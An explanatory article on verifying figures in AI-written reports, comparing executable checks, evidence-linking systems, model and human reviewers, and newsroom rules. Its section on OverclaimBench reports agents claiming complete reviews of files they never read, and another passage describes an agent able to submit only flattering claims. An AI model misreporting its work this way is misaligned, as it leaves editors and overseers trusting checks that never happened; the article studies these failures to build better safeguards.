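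*From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a stricter rule for business reports. The system reruns the query behind every number and withholds any number that doesn't match the result. This catches miscopied figures, but it can't show that the query measures the right thing. If a company counts each school group as one visit, rerunning a query on its visits column will reproduce the same questionable total.

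A more independent test is to compare the results with known totals from outside the model's work. If the museums' annual report gives 616,000 visits for 2024 and a query returns twice that number, 1,232,000, the query has evidently included the row of totals.

### What a correct check lets through

Even a perfect translation can test only what the table contains. The museum table produces the following results:

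| Statement | What a program can compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Most museums grew in 2024." | One of four grew. | Rejected |
| "Harbour recovered in 2024 thanks to its new exhibition." | Visits rose from 250,000 to 300,000. | No verdict on the cause |
| "Harbour will have 350,000 visits in 2025." | There are no data for 2025. | No verdict |
| "Total visits rose by 5.7 percent in 2024." | 616/583 − 1 = 0.057 | Passed |

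The statement about the exhibition is risky because only part of it can be checked. If the software confirms the rise and colors the whole sentence green, an editor may think it has confirmed the cause too. Each claim in a sentence needs its own verdict, and any claim without a query should be visibly marked as unresolved. Aletheia's "unverifiable" label could serve this purpose.

Common tests may reward a verifier for overlooking unsupported details. One claim in Saha and colleagues' financial data says a company's franchising revenue rose by 40.6 percent because it had more stores, despite inflation and intense competition. The documents confirmed the increase but didn't explicitly mention intense competition. A verifier rejected the claim for that reason, and the researchers count the rejection as an error because the main point was correct. Their instructions for the other scientific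 and technical claims likewise tell the model not to reject a claim over minor details it can't verify. That may be reasonable when each claim gets a single label, but a publisher would want to know about the unsupported part.

Selective framing passes for a different reason, which is that the statement is accurate. "Total visits rose by 5.7 percent in 2024" translates into a clear query, and the query returns the claimed number. The same table shows that visits have fallen since 2022, but checking the statement doesn't require that comparison, so better arithmetic can't expose the omission. Varying the start year, as in the test of Giuliani's adoption claim, can expose it, but that means checking statements the writer didn't make.

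Fu and colleagues give a similar example for Aletheia. The statement "The unemployment rate experienced a decrease between April 2020 and March 2023" is accurate, but the period begins just after unemployment shot up at the start of the pandemic. Aletheia accepts the statement because it compares only the first and last values of a trend. If the writer adds that the decrease indicates a strong job market, Aletheia still checks only the decrease. The researchers suggest showing users a chart of a longer period, which would help an editor who looks at it.

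Statements about very small groups can mislead in the same way. GPT-OSS 120B wrote that all patients with a diastolic blood pressure of 70 had arthritis. The check returned true, but only one patient had that blood pressure. The prompt had told the model to avoid conditions that apply to only one or two people, but a truth check doesn't enforce that instruction. A program could easily do so by counting the rows behind each statement and flagging any "all" or "most" based on fewer than, say, five.

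## Linking each statement to its evidence during writing

A program that checks finished text has to guess which calculation each statement describes, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong verdict. A system can avoid the guess by recording the calculation when it writes the statement. This record, called the statement's provenance, traces the words back through the computations to the data.

To link a statement to its evidence, a database can put the numbers into the text, a model can declare the evidence for each statement, or an agent can build a graph that leads from the data to the conclusion. The statement "Harbour took 49 percent of all visits in 2024" is a useful test for all three methods because 49 isn't in the museum table.

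### A template that the database fills

*FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) describes a system in which the language model writes the words and a database supplies the values. The model receives the user's question and the table's schema (the names and types of its columns), then writes one or more SQL queries and a text template with blanks. The database runs the queries on the table, and an ordinary program puts the results into the blanks.

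If the user asks which museum had the largest share of visits in 2024, the query might look like this:

```
SELECT museum,
       ROUND(100.0 * visits /
         (SELECT SUM(visits) FROM museums
          WHERE year = 2024)) AS share
FROM museums WHERE year = 2024
ORDER BY visits DESC LIMIT 1;
```

The template, slightly simplified, would be:

```
{{ museum }} took {{ share }} percent of all visits in 2024.
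```

The query returns "Harbour" and 49, and the program prints the sentence. The model never handles the 49, so it can't miscopy or miscalculate it, and anyone who doubts the number can rerun the query.

The model first lists questions and filters that clarify the request, such as leaving expenses out of an income summary, then writes the query, and finally writes the template. At each stage, three models vote on whether the result is acceptable, and their comments go back to the writing model for another attempt.

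Showing the model only the schema protects private data but hides problems in the rows, such as the museum table's row of totals. With that row included, the query above would produce "Total took 50 percent of all visits in 2024". Any editor would catch that error, but a wrong share for Harbour alone would be much harder to spot.

Human evaluators examined 200 of the system's summaries. The queries matched the user's intent in 97 percent of cases and returned correct results in 94 percent, and the templates reproduced those results faithfully in 98 percent. Yuan and colleagues multiply the last two figures to estimate that about 92 percent of the summaries are factually correct. Most of the errors therefore come from the queries, about 6 percent of which gave wrong results even though the three models had voted to approve them. The paper reports an overall error rate of 3 percent for the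 vote, but that figure averages in the first stage, where no errors occurred.

A template works for any table with the same columns, so a museum association could review one template and use it every year. The fixed words need as much attention as the query. If the template reads "Visits recovered to {{ total }}", next year's summary will say "recovered" even if visits fell. A template can include a condition that picks the right verb, but whoever writes it has to anticipate that visits might fall. Renaming a column can also break the query.

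Writing the template before seeing the values helps prevent selective claims. A model that works only from column names can't choose the start year that produces the most flattering change. It may still compare 2024 with 2023 by default, but it will then make the same comparison whether the results are good or bad.

### Declared evidence and four rules

Templates are rigid, so *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) lets the language model write its own sentences but requires a declaration with each one. The test case is credit-card recommendations. An optimization program picks the one to three cards that best suit a customer's spending and outputs its results as numbered records. The language model then explains the recommendation and lists, for each statement, the records it relied on, the names and numbers it used, and the type of statement, such as a comparison or the justification of a fee.

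Applied to the museums, a record and a statement might look like this:

```
Record:     ev_3, type SHARE, Harbour, 2024, 48.7

Statement:  "Harbour took 48.7 percent of all visits in 2024."
Declared:   type SHARE; evidence ev_3;
            entities Harbour; numbers 48.7, 2024
```

A program then applies four rules, which Gupta calls gates. No language model is involved at this point.

| Gate | Rule | Result for the statement |
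|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every cited record exists. | ev_3 exists. |
| Entities | Every declared name is on the list of allowed names. | Harbour is on the list. |
| Numbers | Every declared number matches an allowed number exactly. | 48.7 and 2024 are on the list. |
| Type | The statement cites the kind of record that its type requires. | A statement about a share cites a SHARE record. |

The statement passes. The version with "49 percent" would fail the third gate because 49 isn't on the list, even though it is a correct rounding. The model can receive the error messages and try once more. Readers see only the statements that pass.

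The gates can also let false statements through. The lists of allowed names and numbers apply to the whole explanation rather than to each record. The false statement "The Abbey took 48.7 percent of all visits in 2024" could cite ev_3, declare "Abbey" and "48.7", and pass all four gates, because both the name and the number are on the lists. Numbers from 0 to 3 are always allowed, so "Two museums lost visitors in 2024" would pass the number gate even though three did.

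#### What the rejection rates measure

Gupta tested three models on 150 combinations of a customer profile and a goal, such as earning cash back. The table shows the results when the models received all the records.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements rejected before repair | 80.3% | 59.9% | 47.9% |
| Statements rejected after one repair pass | 72.0% | 58.7% | 45.7% |
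| Accepted statements per explanation before repair | 1.60 | 4.29 | 7.15 |
| Accepted statements per explanation after repair | 1.74 | 3.58 | 6.67 |

The repair pass clearly lowered GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate and slightly lowered Sonnet's, while Llama's change was within the margin of error. But Llama's and Sonnet's explanations had fewer accepted statements after the pass (by 0.71 and 0.47 on average). A lower rejection rate can mean that a model wrote less. A second pass with Sonnet made no clear difference.

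After repair, between 97 and 100 percent of the rejected statements broke the type rule, so the first row shouldn't be read as the share of false statements. All 841 of Sonnet's rejected statements broke the rule, and only one also had a problem with a number. Gupta examined 139 such failures in a smaller run and found that 138 cited at least one record, but not of the required type. The original prompt didn't list which type of record each type of statement needs, so the models were mostly breaking a rule they hadn't been given. The repair messages did state the rule, but most of the failures remained.

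Three people reviewed 25 of the type rule's rejections, and a majority agreed with 22 of them. But a statement with the wrong record attached can still be true.

The number gate also rejects some correct values because it compares characters, so 2400.0 fails against 2400.00. In a separate sample of 25 statements, all three reviewers accepted four that the program had rejected, mainly because of formatting differences like this. GPT-4o-mini's 388 number errors before repair include such mismatches, so they don't show how often it got a value wrong. Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would prevent these mismatches.

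The opposite mistake, leaving a claim undeclared, is harder to fix because the program checks only the declarations, not the sentence itself. In one case, the text mentioned "general purchases", which wasn't an allowed name, but the statement passed because the model had left the declaration empty. Similarly, "Harbour took 60 percent of all visits in 2024" would pass if the model cited ev_3 and declared no numbers. A simple search could find undeclared numbers, but undeclared causal claims can be worded in too many ways for that.

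The type gate might help catch unsupported causal statements. A developer could require each causal statement to cite an experiment or a named outside source, and the museum table contains neither. This would work only if the model labeled its causal statements correctly. If it labeled "Harbour recovered thanks to its new exhibition" as a statement about a change, the gate would require only a record of visits.

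#### A judge that preferred whatever came first

Gupta also had GPT-4o compare pairs of explanations for usefulness. One explanation in each pair consisted of the statements that had passed the gates. The other was an unfiltered explanation by a model given only a brief summary of the recommendation. GPT-4o had no access to the records.

The judge compared 150 pairs of texts twice, once in each order, and chose the first text in 83 percent of the 300 comparisons. A judge that responded only to content would have chosen the first text exactly half the time, since each text came first once. In 99 pairs (66 percent), the judge chose a different text when the order changed. The two percentages are consistent if it chose the first text both times in those 99 pairs. That would give 198 choices of the first text, and the other 51 pairs would add one each, for a total of 249 out of 300.

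When the judge chose consistently, it usually preferred the unfiltered text. This isn't surprising, because a few surviving statements strung together read worse than a complete explanation. A developer who used this judge to choose between the two systems would therefore probably pick the one without checks. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may be less affected by the order of the texts, but no judge can assess accuracy without the evidence.

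Gupta didn't compare the system with a plain template, which is a gap. One accepted statement lists only a card's earnings, credits, fee and net value, which a template could have produced without a language model or any rejected drafts.

### A graph from the data to the conclusion

The records in Gupta's test came from an existing program. With an uploaded spreadsheet, somebody has to compute them first, and Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, have the agent record its evidence as it does the analysis. The agent works in Python and builds a graph with two kinds of nodes, one for data and computed values and one for claims in plain language. Three operations extend the graph:

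1. **Computation** links a new value to the values it came from. This happens automatically whenever the agent runs code, and the system keeps the input files and the code so that anyone can repeat the calculation.
2. **Bind** turns computed values into a claim. The agent writes a sentence with blanks and names an existing variable for each blank, and the software fills them in. It rejects sentences without blanks.
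3. **Infer** derives a new claim from earlier ones. The agent has to name the claims it starts from and give its reasoning.

The agent ends by submitting the claims that make up its answer. For the museums, the code could look like this:

```
total = visits["2024"].sum()
harbour = 100 * visits.loc["Harbour", "2024"] / total
abbey = 100 * visits.loc["Abbey", "2024"] / total

c1 = bind("Harbour took {h:.0f} percent of all visits in 2024.",
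          h=harbour)
c2 = bind("The Abbey came second with {a:.0f} percent.",
          a=abbey)
c3 = infer([c1, c2],
           conclusion="The museums' total depends mainly on Harbour.",
           reasoning="No other museum's share comes close.")
submit_answer([c1, c3])
```

The path for the test statement runs from the table to `total` and `harbour`, and from there to c1. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion in c3 can check the two claims that support it, and one who doubts the 49 percent can check the calculation. If the sum included the row of totals, the reviewer would find the mistake in the first line.

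Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to link each statement to its evidence while writing. They first had it imitate examples from a larger model, then rewarded it for code that ran, inferences that followed from their premises, and good final answers. Rewarding only the final answer made the evidence worse.

#### How much of the answer the evidence supports

To compare VeriGraph with other agents, the researchers measured a "grounding rate". This is a different use of the word from "grounded" in the sense of naming only what occurs in the source table. A language model splits each final answer into single claims. A program then searches the agent's evidence for the passages that share the most words and numbers with each claim, and a model judge decides whether they support it:

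$$\text{grounding rate} = \frac{\text{claims that the agent's evidence supports}}{\text{all claims in the answers}}$$

The next table shows this rate and an overall score for answer quality, where higher is better. All the agents could write and run Python, but only VeriGraph built a graph.

| Agent | Grounding rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph-8B | 87.61% | 73.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.52% | 72.01 |
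| GPT-5.2 | 74.17% | 64.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.16% | 71.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.57% | 73.22 |
| DataMind | 71.64% | 55.06 |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 59.52% | 62.35 |

The gain over the untrained Qwen3-8B is large. The paper reports that VeriGraph leads the strongest general-purpose agent by 14 percentage points, but this compares it with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best overall score in that group. Its lead over GPT-5.4, which had the group's best grounding rate, is 9 points.

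Part of that lead may come from how the researchers measured it. For the other agents, the evidence was the full transcript of their reasoning, code and results. For VeriGraph, it was the claims in the graph, which are sentences that the agent wrote and the software then assembled into the answer. The answer will naturally resemble those sentences, so if one of them misdescribed a number, the judge could find the same false description in both places and count the claim as supported.

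The grounding rate also covers only the claims an agent makes, not whether they answer the question. A version of VeriGraph trained on single steps but not whole tasks had the highest grounding rate in the paper, 95.01 percent, but its overall score fell to 37.78.

### A correct link to a false statement

Bind requires a link to a variable that exists, but it doesn't compare the sentence with what the variable means. The software would accept this line without complaint:

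```
bind("The Abbey took {h:.0f} percent of all visits in 2024.",
     h=harbour)
```

Jin and colleagues write that the check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". A reviewer can still trace the false description to a specific link. Infer has the same limit. The software checks that the premises exist and that the reasoning isn't empty, so the agent could derive "Harbour's new exhibition was a success" from its share of visits. Another model penalized such unsupported conclusions during training, but nothing blocks them when the agent is in use.

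The agent's report on 138,236 card payments, one of the paper's own showcases, illustrates the problem. A reader can trace each of its claims to a calculation. One claim is that fee rates range from 10 to 99 percent, with a mean of 54.3 percent. Card fees are normally a few percent at most, so the agent probably misread the column's unit. Another claim is that 8 a.m. has the highest rate of fraud disputes between 8 and 10 a.m., at 6.43 percent. That may be correct, but the rate for all payments is 7.79 percent, so the report highlights an hour with a below-average dispute rate.

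The report also infers that fraud risk is concentrated in three places, including payments with a certain authorization code and payments by credit card, because the three findings "independently" point to high risk. But payments with that code account for about 10,766 disputes (42.28 percent of 25,463), and the whole dataset has about 10,769, so the findings largely count the same disputes again. Readers can easily discover this from the graph, but only if they do the multiplication.

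Attaching a real number to the wrong thing is a common error even for current models. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about American companies' official filings. One question was how many shares of a video-game company the investment group Point72 held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which is in the filing but is the number held by a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

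The researchers checked separately whether a number matched its source and whether it referred to the right company, quantity, period and unit. Between 95 and 99 percent of each model's numbers matched. Of the claims that failed any check, 67.5 to 81.8 percent had a matching number with the wrong meaning. This category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, but it was still the largest kind of failure when those cases were excluded. For totals of whole investment groups, about 91 percent of the numbers matched, but fewer than half referred to the right thing.

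A list of allowed numbers can't catch a real number attached to the wrong claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labeled 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers.

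Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the labels in the data file. It repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers to test whether the real one fits better than chance would explain. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. In the museum example, such a checker would have to find "Abbey" near 48.7 in the evidence, but it would find "Harbour".

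Recording the evidence for each statement during writing is more reliable than asking the model to cite it afterward. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes testing cited evidence by giving the model only the cited passage and checking whether it reaches the same answer, and reports that roughly half of the passages that models cited failed. An answer that passes can still be wrong, because a model can misread the same passage the same way twice.

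### Accurate but one-sided

Once a system can reject statements, it has to do something with them. Gupta's system deletes them, which is safe for each statement but not necessarily for the page. Suppose a draft about the museums contains three statements, and the list of allowed numbers gives the fall since 2022 as 17.9 percent:

| Draft statement | Number on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Total visits rose by 5.7 percent in 2024." | 5.7 | Kept |
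| "Harbour gained 50,000 visits." | 50,000 | Kept |
| "Total visits were still 18 percent below 2022." | 17.9 | Deleted |

All three statements are true, but the program deletes the last one because of its rounding. Readers then see only the good news, just as they would if a writer had left out 2022 on purpose.

The risk depends on how much a filter deletes. Suppose every statement passes with probability q, independently of the others. If a headline survives, the statement that puts it in perspective is missing with probability

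$$P(\text{context missing} \mid \text{headline kept}) = 1 - q$$

At Sonnet's acceptance rate after repair, 54.3 percent, the filter would delete a given statement of context 46 percent of the time. If it accepted 99 percent of statements, it would do so 1 percent of the time. Real deletions aren't independent, and they may well fall on context more often, because statements that provide context are often comparisons. Comparisons caused the most type errors for all three of Gupta's models, although the models may simply have written many of them.

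A strict filter also deletes many sound claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certified only about a quarter of all claims, so deleting the rest would remove most of a paper. Yet annotators could trace 57 percent of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72 percent in another.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that any filter can reach an accuracy target by deleting enough, since an empty output contains no errors. The paper therefore reports both how much the filter keeps and how accurate it is. Its method for filtering step-by-step reasoning kept close to 80 percent of claims at 90 percent factuality, and nearly 90 percent at 85 percent factuality. In Gupta's test, 24.7 percent of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no accepted statements even after repair, compared with 1.3 percent of Sonnet's. Gupta suggests requiring a minimum number of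 statements, falling back on a template or using a stronger model.

Requiring a minimum number of statements wouldn't have fixed the museum page, because two favorable statements might well be enough to meet it. A better rule would require certain statements to appear together. The developer could mark the comparison with 2022 as required context for the 5.7 percent, so that the system prints both or neither. If the comparison fails a gate, the system would try to repair it and hold back the headline until it passes. A template in the style of FACTS can easily keep the two together by putting both numbers in one sentence.

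VeriGraph deletes nothing, but its agent decides which claims to submit. The agent could compute a rise since 2023 and a fall since 2022, bind both to their evidence, and submit only the rise. The evidence for the final answer would then link the rise to the table and omit the fall. A developer could keep the unsubmitted claims and show them to an editor, who would see that the agent had found the fall and left it out. Keeping these claims wouldn't reveal the fall if the agent never looked at 2022.

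## Review by models and by people before publication

Reading the finished text can catch failures that recomputing statements and following links do not. For example, an editor who remembers 2022 can notice that a museum summary leaves that year out, even if no program has calculated the decline. But reviewers, whether language models or people, also miss errors and raise false alarms.

### How a model judge marks errors

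Some model judges score a whole text or pick the better of two. The GPT-4o judge in Gupta's test compared two texts and usually chose whichever came first. An editor can't tell from a score of 3 out of 5 what to correct. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues tested judges that mark the exact words at fault.

The judge receives the data, the text, a list of error categories, and guidelines for borderline cases such as rounding. For each error, it writes a short reason, copies the faulty words and picks a category. A program then finds the copied words in the text and highlights them. A mark in a museum summary might look like this:

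```
{"reason": "The table gives 180 for 2024; 190 is the 2023 figure.",
 "text": "The Abbey had 190,000 visits",
 "annotation_type": 0}
```

Here, 0 stands for a contradiction of the data, and the other categories are uncheckable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. A judge could therefore mark "Total visits rose by 5.7 percent in 2024" as misleading, even though an executable check would pass it. But the judge can only mark words in the text, and Kasner and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to finding omissions.

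To compare a judge's marks with a person's, the researchers measured how much they overlap. For a single pair of marks,

$$precision = \frac{\text{shared characters}}{\text{characters the judge marked}} \qquad recall = \frac{\text{shared characters}}{\text{characters the person marked}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot precision \cdot recall}{precision + recall}$$

Suppose the judge marks "The Abbey had 190,000 visits" (28 characters) and the person marks only "190,000" (7 characters). Precision is 7/28, or 0.25, recall is 1, and F₁ is 0.40, although both found the same mistake. F₁ can therefore be well below 1 even when the judge and the person largely agree. The strict version of the measure counts an overlap only if both also chose the same category.

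### How well judges agree with people

Kasner and colleagues tested six language models as judges of 1,200 generated texts about weather, phones and football matches. Forty-five crowdworkers, who had passed a qualification test that most applicants failed, marked the same texts. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with them most closely, with a strict F₁ of 0.33, while Llama 3.3 reached only 0.18. Seven of the researchers, who knew the guidelines well, agreed with one another at an average of 0.44 on a separate set of 12 texts.

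When people disagree this much, a judge that differs from a person may be the one that is right. The researchers therefore examined a sample of marks from each side and decided whether each one pointed to a real error:

| Marks by | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 52 | 14 | 13 | 26 | 3 |
| Crowdworkers | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |

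In a sample of 108 marks by models and 108 by crowdworkers, 48 percent of the models' marks and 45 percent of the crowdworkers' were fully correct. The models' figure is 49.5 percent if it includes a second task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. The sample contained equal numbers of marks from each category, so these aren't the rates an editor would see in practice, but they suggest the models were no worse than the crowdworkers.

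The six models in this average also differed widely in accuracy. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. Only 2 of their 54 marks were incorrect, compared with 24 of 54 for the other three. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and current judges are probably better.

Some false alarms came from model judges treating correctly rounded numbers as misleading, which clearer guidelines could prevent. Others came from misreading the data, as when a judge claimed that wind speed measurements were missing when they were there. Despite these errors, low cost is a strong argument for using model judges. Marking 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with crowdworkers, so a publisher could afford to run a judge on every draft.

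*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) reports even lower agreement. It studies the short selling points that a language model writes from hotel descriptions. The researchers paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in 496 of these selling points, with two people reviewing each one. The table gives the strict F₁ between pairs of reviewers.

| Reviewers compared | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
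|---|---|---|
| Two crowdworkers | 0.19–0.20 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o and a crowdworker | 0.08–0.09 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Gemma 3 and a crowdworker | 0.04–0.07 | 0.07–0.10 |

Schmidtová and colleagues write that no model matches the agreement between people, but GPT-4o matched it on the shorter descriptions. This is weak evidence for the model, because the people hardly agreed with each other. Only 24 percent of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, although they could earn a bonus for passing. One check was a selling point that promised views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Company experts then examined 60 of the crowdworkers' marks and found no actual error in 32.

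GPT-4o marked 556 errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while the two groups of people marked 320 and 315. An editor who used GPT-4o would waste time on false alarms. The o3-mini model marked very few errors, and though those were accurate, an editor who used it would publish the errors it missed. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors, so a publisher can't assume that a new instruction will have the intended effect.

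On a related set of 120 hotel texts, the number of words a text shared with its source predicted how many people would see an error about as well as the best method the researchers tried (a correlation of 0.63, against 0.67). Counting shared words works for hotel texts because they mostly repeat their source, but it doesn't work for calculated figures such as Harbour's share of visits.

### Claims that are mostly right

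A judge may also approve a claim because its most noticeable part is correct. Consider the claim "Harbour gained 50,000 visits in 2024, more than it had lost the year before." A judge can confirm the gain from two cells. The comparison is false, because Harbour lost 150,000 visits in 2023, but checking it requires a third cell and another subtraction.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built false claims from clinical reports, scientific tables and charts. The obvious part of each claim is supported, but a relation between several pieces of evidence is wrong. All eight commercial models they tested accepted more of these claims than of ordinary false ones, in which the most prominent number, name or trend is wrong. The gap varied a lot between models. For tables, GPT-5.4 rejected 93 percent of the ordinary false claims and 91 percent of the harder ones, while Gemini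 3 Flash rejected 89 and 74 percent.

When the researchers instructed Gemini to confirm every part of a claim, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones. Listing the relevant facts for the models didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts relate to one another did. This suggests that the models had trouble combining facts rather than finding them. For the museum sentence, a program could calculate the loss of 150,000 and give it to the judge along with the gain, so the judge would only have to compare two numbers.

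### What helps people check a text

Careful human review is slow. Before the experiment in *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), two doctors checked generated summaries of medical notes and the links between each summary and its note. A typical summary had 150 words and a typical note had 300, and each pair took them 10 to 25 minutes to check.

The experiment tested whether links between a summary and its source note help patients. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the matching passage in the note lit up. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4. The questions required them to notice that the summary and the note disagreed.

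| | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with errors | 70% | 12.5% |
| Average time, summaries with errors | 1.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 90% | 75% |

Each percentage comes from only 40 answers, so the difference for verified summaries could be due to chance, but the difference for summaries with errors is far too large for that. Participants without links were just as confident in their answers as those with links, although seven in eight of their answers were wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a review has worked.

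A language model wrote the summary and then added links to the source passages. Doctors checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct. Most of the incorrect links came from errors in the summary itself. These links can still be useful, because a link to a passage that contradicts a claim shows the reader what is wrong. But a link to an unrelated passage could make a false claim look well supported.

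#### Full documents, passages or explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three aids for checking answers in an experiment with 162 people. Each participant judged 15 answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

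The published averages also make it possible to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught. Accuracy counts right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while the acceptance rate counts everything accepted. If c is the share of wrong answers caught, then

$$accuracy - acceptance = 0.3c - 0.3(1 - c)$$

Solving for c gives the last column.

| Aid | Accuracy | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
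|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 45.8 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 33.0 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model explanation | 80.8% | 25.4 | 86.5% | about 40% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance, but the group with explanations missed most of the wrong answers. Its accuracy was still reasonable because it accepted almost every answer, and 70 percent of the answers were right. If only 10 percent had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, this group would have had the highest accuracy of the three, about 92 percent, while still missing six in ten errors. A publisher testing a review process should therefore measure the share of errors caught as well as overall accuracy.

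The explanations may have been unusually persuasive. Irons and colleagues told participants that another AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed that model to justify the answer. Even so, some of its explanations for wrong answers included objections. Explanations might work better if the model were instructed to look for evidence against the claim.

People who were given passages took over a quarter less time, with no sign that they caught fewer errors. But they rejected about 16 percent of the right answers, compared with 9 percent for those with the full article. Three paragraphs sometimes don't contain all the evidence for an answer that combines several points. In a fact sheet, the cells behind a statement serve the same purpose as a passage. An editor who sees 300 and 616 next to "49 percent" can do the division, but can't check the figure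 from a note like "this figure is consistent with the data."

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent that checks a fact sheet usually ends with a report, such as "I verified all 30 statements against the table." This report is also generated text and can be false, so an editor who treats it as the result of the check may be misled.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents accurately report what they have reviewed. In their test, OverclaimBench, twelve models reviewed folders of files, looking, for example, for security problems in a billing program or errors in mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to explain what their review had covered, and the researchers compared these accounts with logs of everything the agents had read. They counted a file as read if even one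 line unique to it had reached the agent. All the files in a task fitted into each model's input.

In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, it was misleading about this, claiming a complete review in 52.8 percent and not mentioning the gap in 27.5 percent. The misleading share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

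An editor sees only the report, so it is more useful to ask how often a report that mentions no unread file is right to do so. There were 366 runs in which the agent had read part of every file and 622 misleading ones:

$$\frac{366}{366 + 622} \approx 0.37$$

A clean report therefore came from a review that had reached every file in only about 37 percent of cases.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of them, while agents that had read part of every file missed 32.4 percent. Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents increased the number of files read, but agents that still didn't complete the review were no more honest about it. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete, because claiming to have finished takes much less work than finishing.

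OverclaimBench has only five tasks, which the researchers designed to be demanding, and an agent may well be more thorough with ten statements and a small table. But a publisher doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report. The software can number the statements, log a result for each one, and block publication until every statement has a result. The log would show whether the checks took place, though it wouldn't prove they were done well.

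### What to do with rejected statements

Even when every statement gets a verdict, someone has to decide what to do with the rejected ones. Suppose a check examines 100 statements, 10 of them false. It catches 90 percent of the false statements and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true ones.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| False | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

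The check rejects 18 statements, half of them wrongly. If the publisher deletes all 18, one false statement is left among the remaining 82, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. The publisher also loses nine true statements, which may include context for the statements it keeps.

The share of rejections that are mistaken depends heavily on how common errors are. If e is the share of false statements, it is

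$$\frac{0.1(1 - e)}{0.1(1 - e) + 0.9e}$$

When the writing model's error rate e is 0.10, half of the alarms are false. When e is 0.01, which may be closer to what a good current model produces from a simple table, 92 percent are false. An editor who sees that many false alarms will probably stop reading them carefully, so a better writing model can make the same check less useful.

Real checks can also raise more false alarms than this one. On the claims about scientific tables, GPT-5.4 caught 93 percent of the ordinary false claims but rejected 24.5 percent of the true ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 statements were false, it would reject about 31 statements, about 22 of them true.

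Having a person review the rejected statements could restore true ones, but it could also put more false ones in print. A perfect reviewer would restore all nine true statements, so 91 would be published, one of them false. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who had the full article accepted about 26 percent of wrong answers. A reviewer who was only that accurate would restore about eight of the nine true statements and two or three false ones, leaving three or four false statements in print. A reviewer with the error rate of the group that saw model explanations would leave about six.

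Those participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and an editor who can see the failed query should do better. Still, the calculation suggests that an editor should restore a rejected statement only after finding the specific mistake in the check, such as a wrong filter or an overly strict rounding rule. Otherwise, it is safer to rewrite the statement and check it again.

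The 90 percent catch rate also applies only to the kind of error used to measure it. A check that catches 90 percent of wrong numbers may miss every statement that is true but misleading.

### Publishers' rules and a correction

The Associated Press, a news agency whose reports appear in many other outlets, requires a person to review generated text. In its 2023 standards, the agency told staff to treat any output of a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". Troy Thibodeaux, the agency's director of products and services, described updating the standards every six months in an interview for News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*.

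AP's July 2026 guidelines let journalists use AI for tasks such as early research, translation, headlines and story summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). AI can't replace fact-checking or editorial judgment, and a journalist must review all of its output, which would include any figures it drafts. A media roundup by White (2026), in *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*, lists another announcement of updated standards in October, so some details may have changed.

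A rule that a journalist must review everything doesn't specify what the review must include. A journalist could follow it by reading a museum summary for style or by recomputing every figure, but these checks would catch very different errors.

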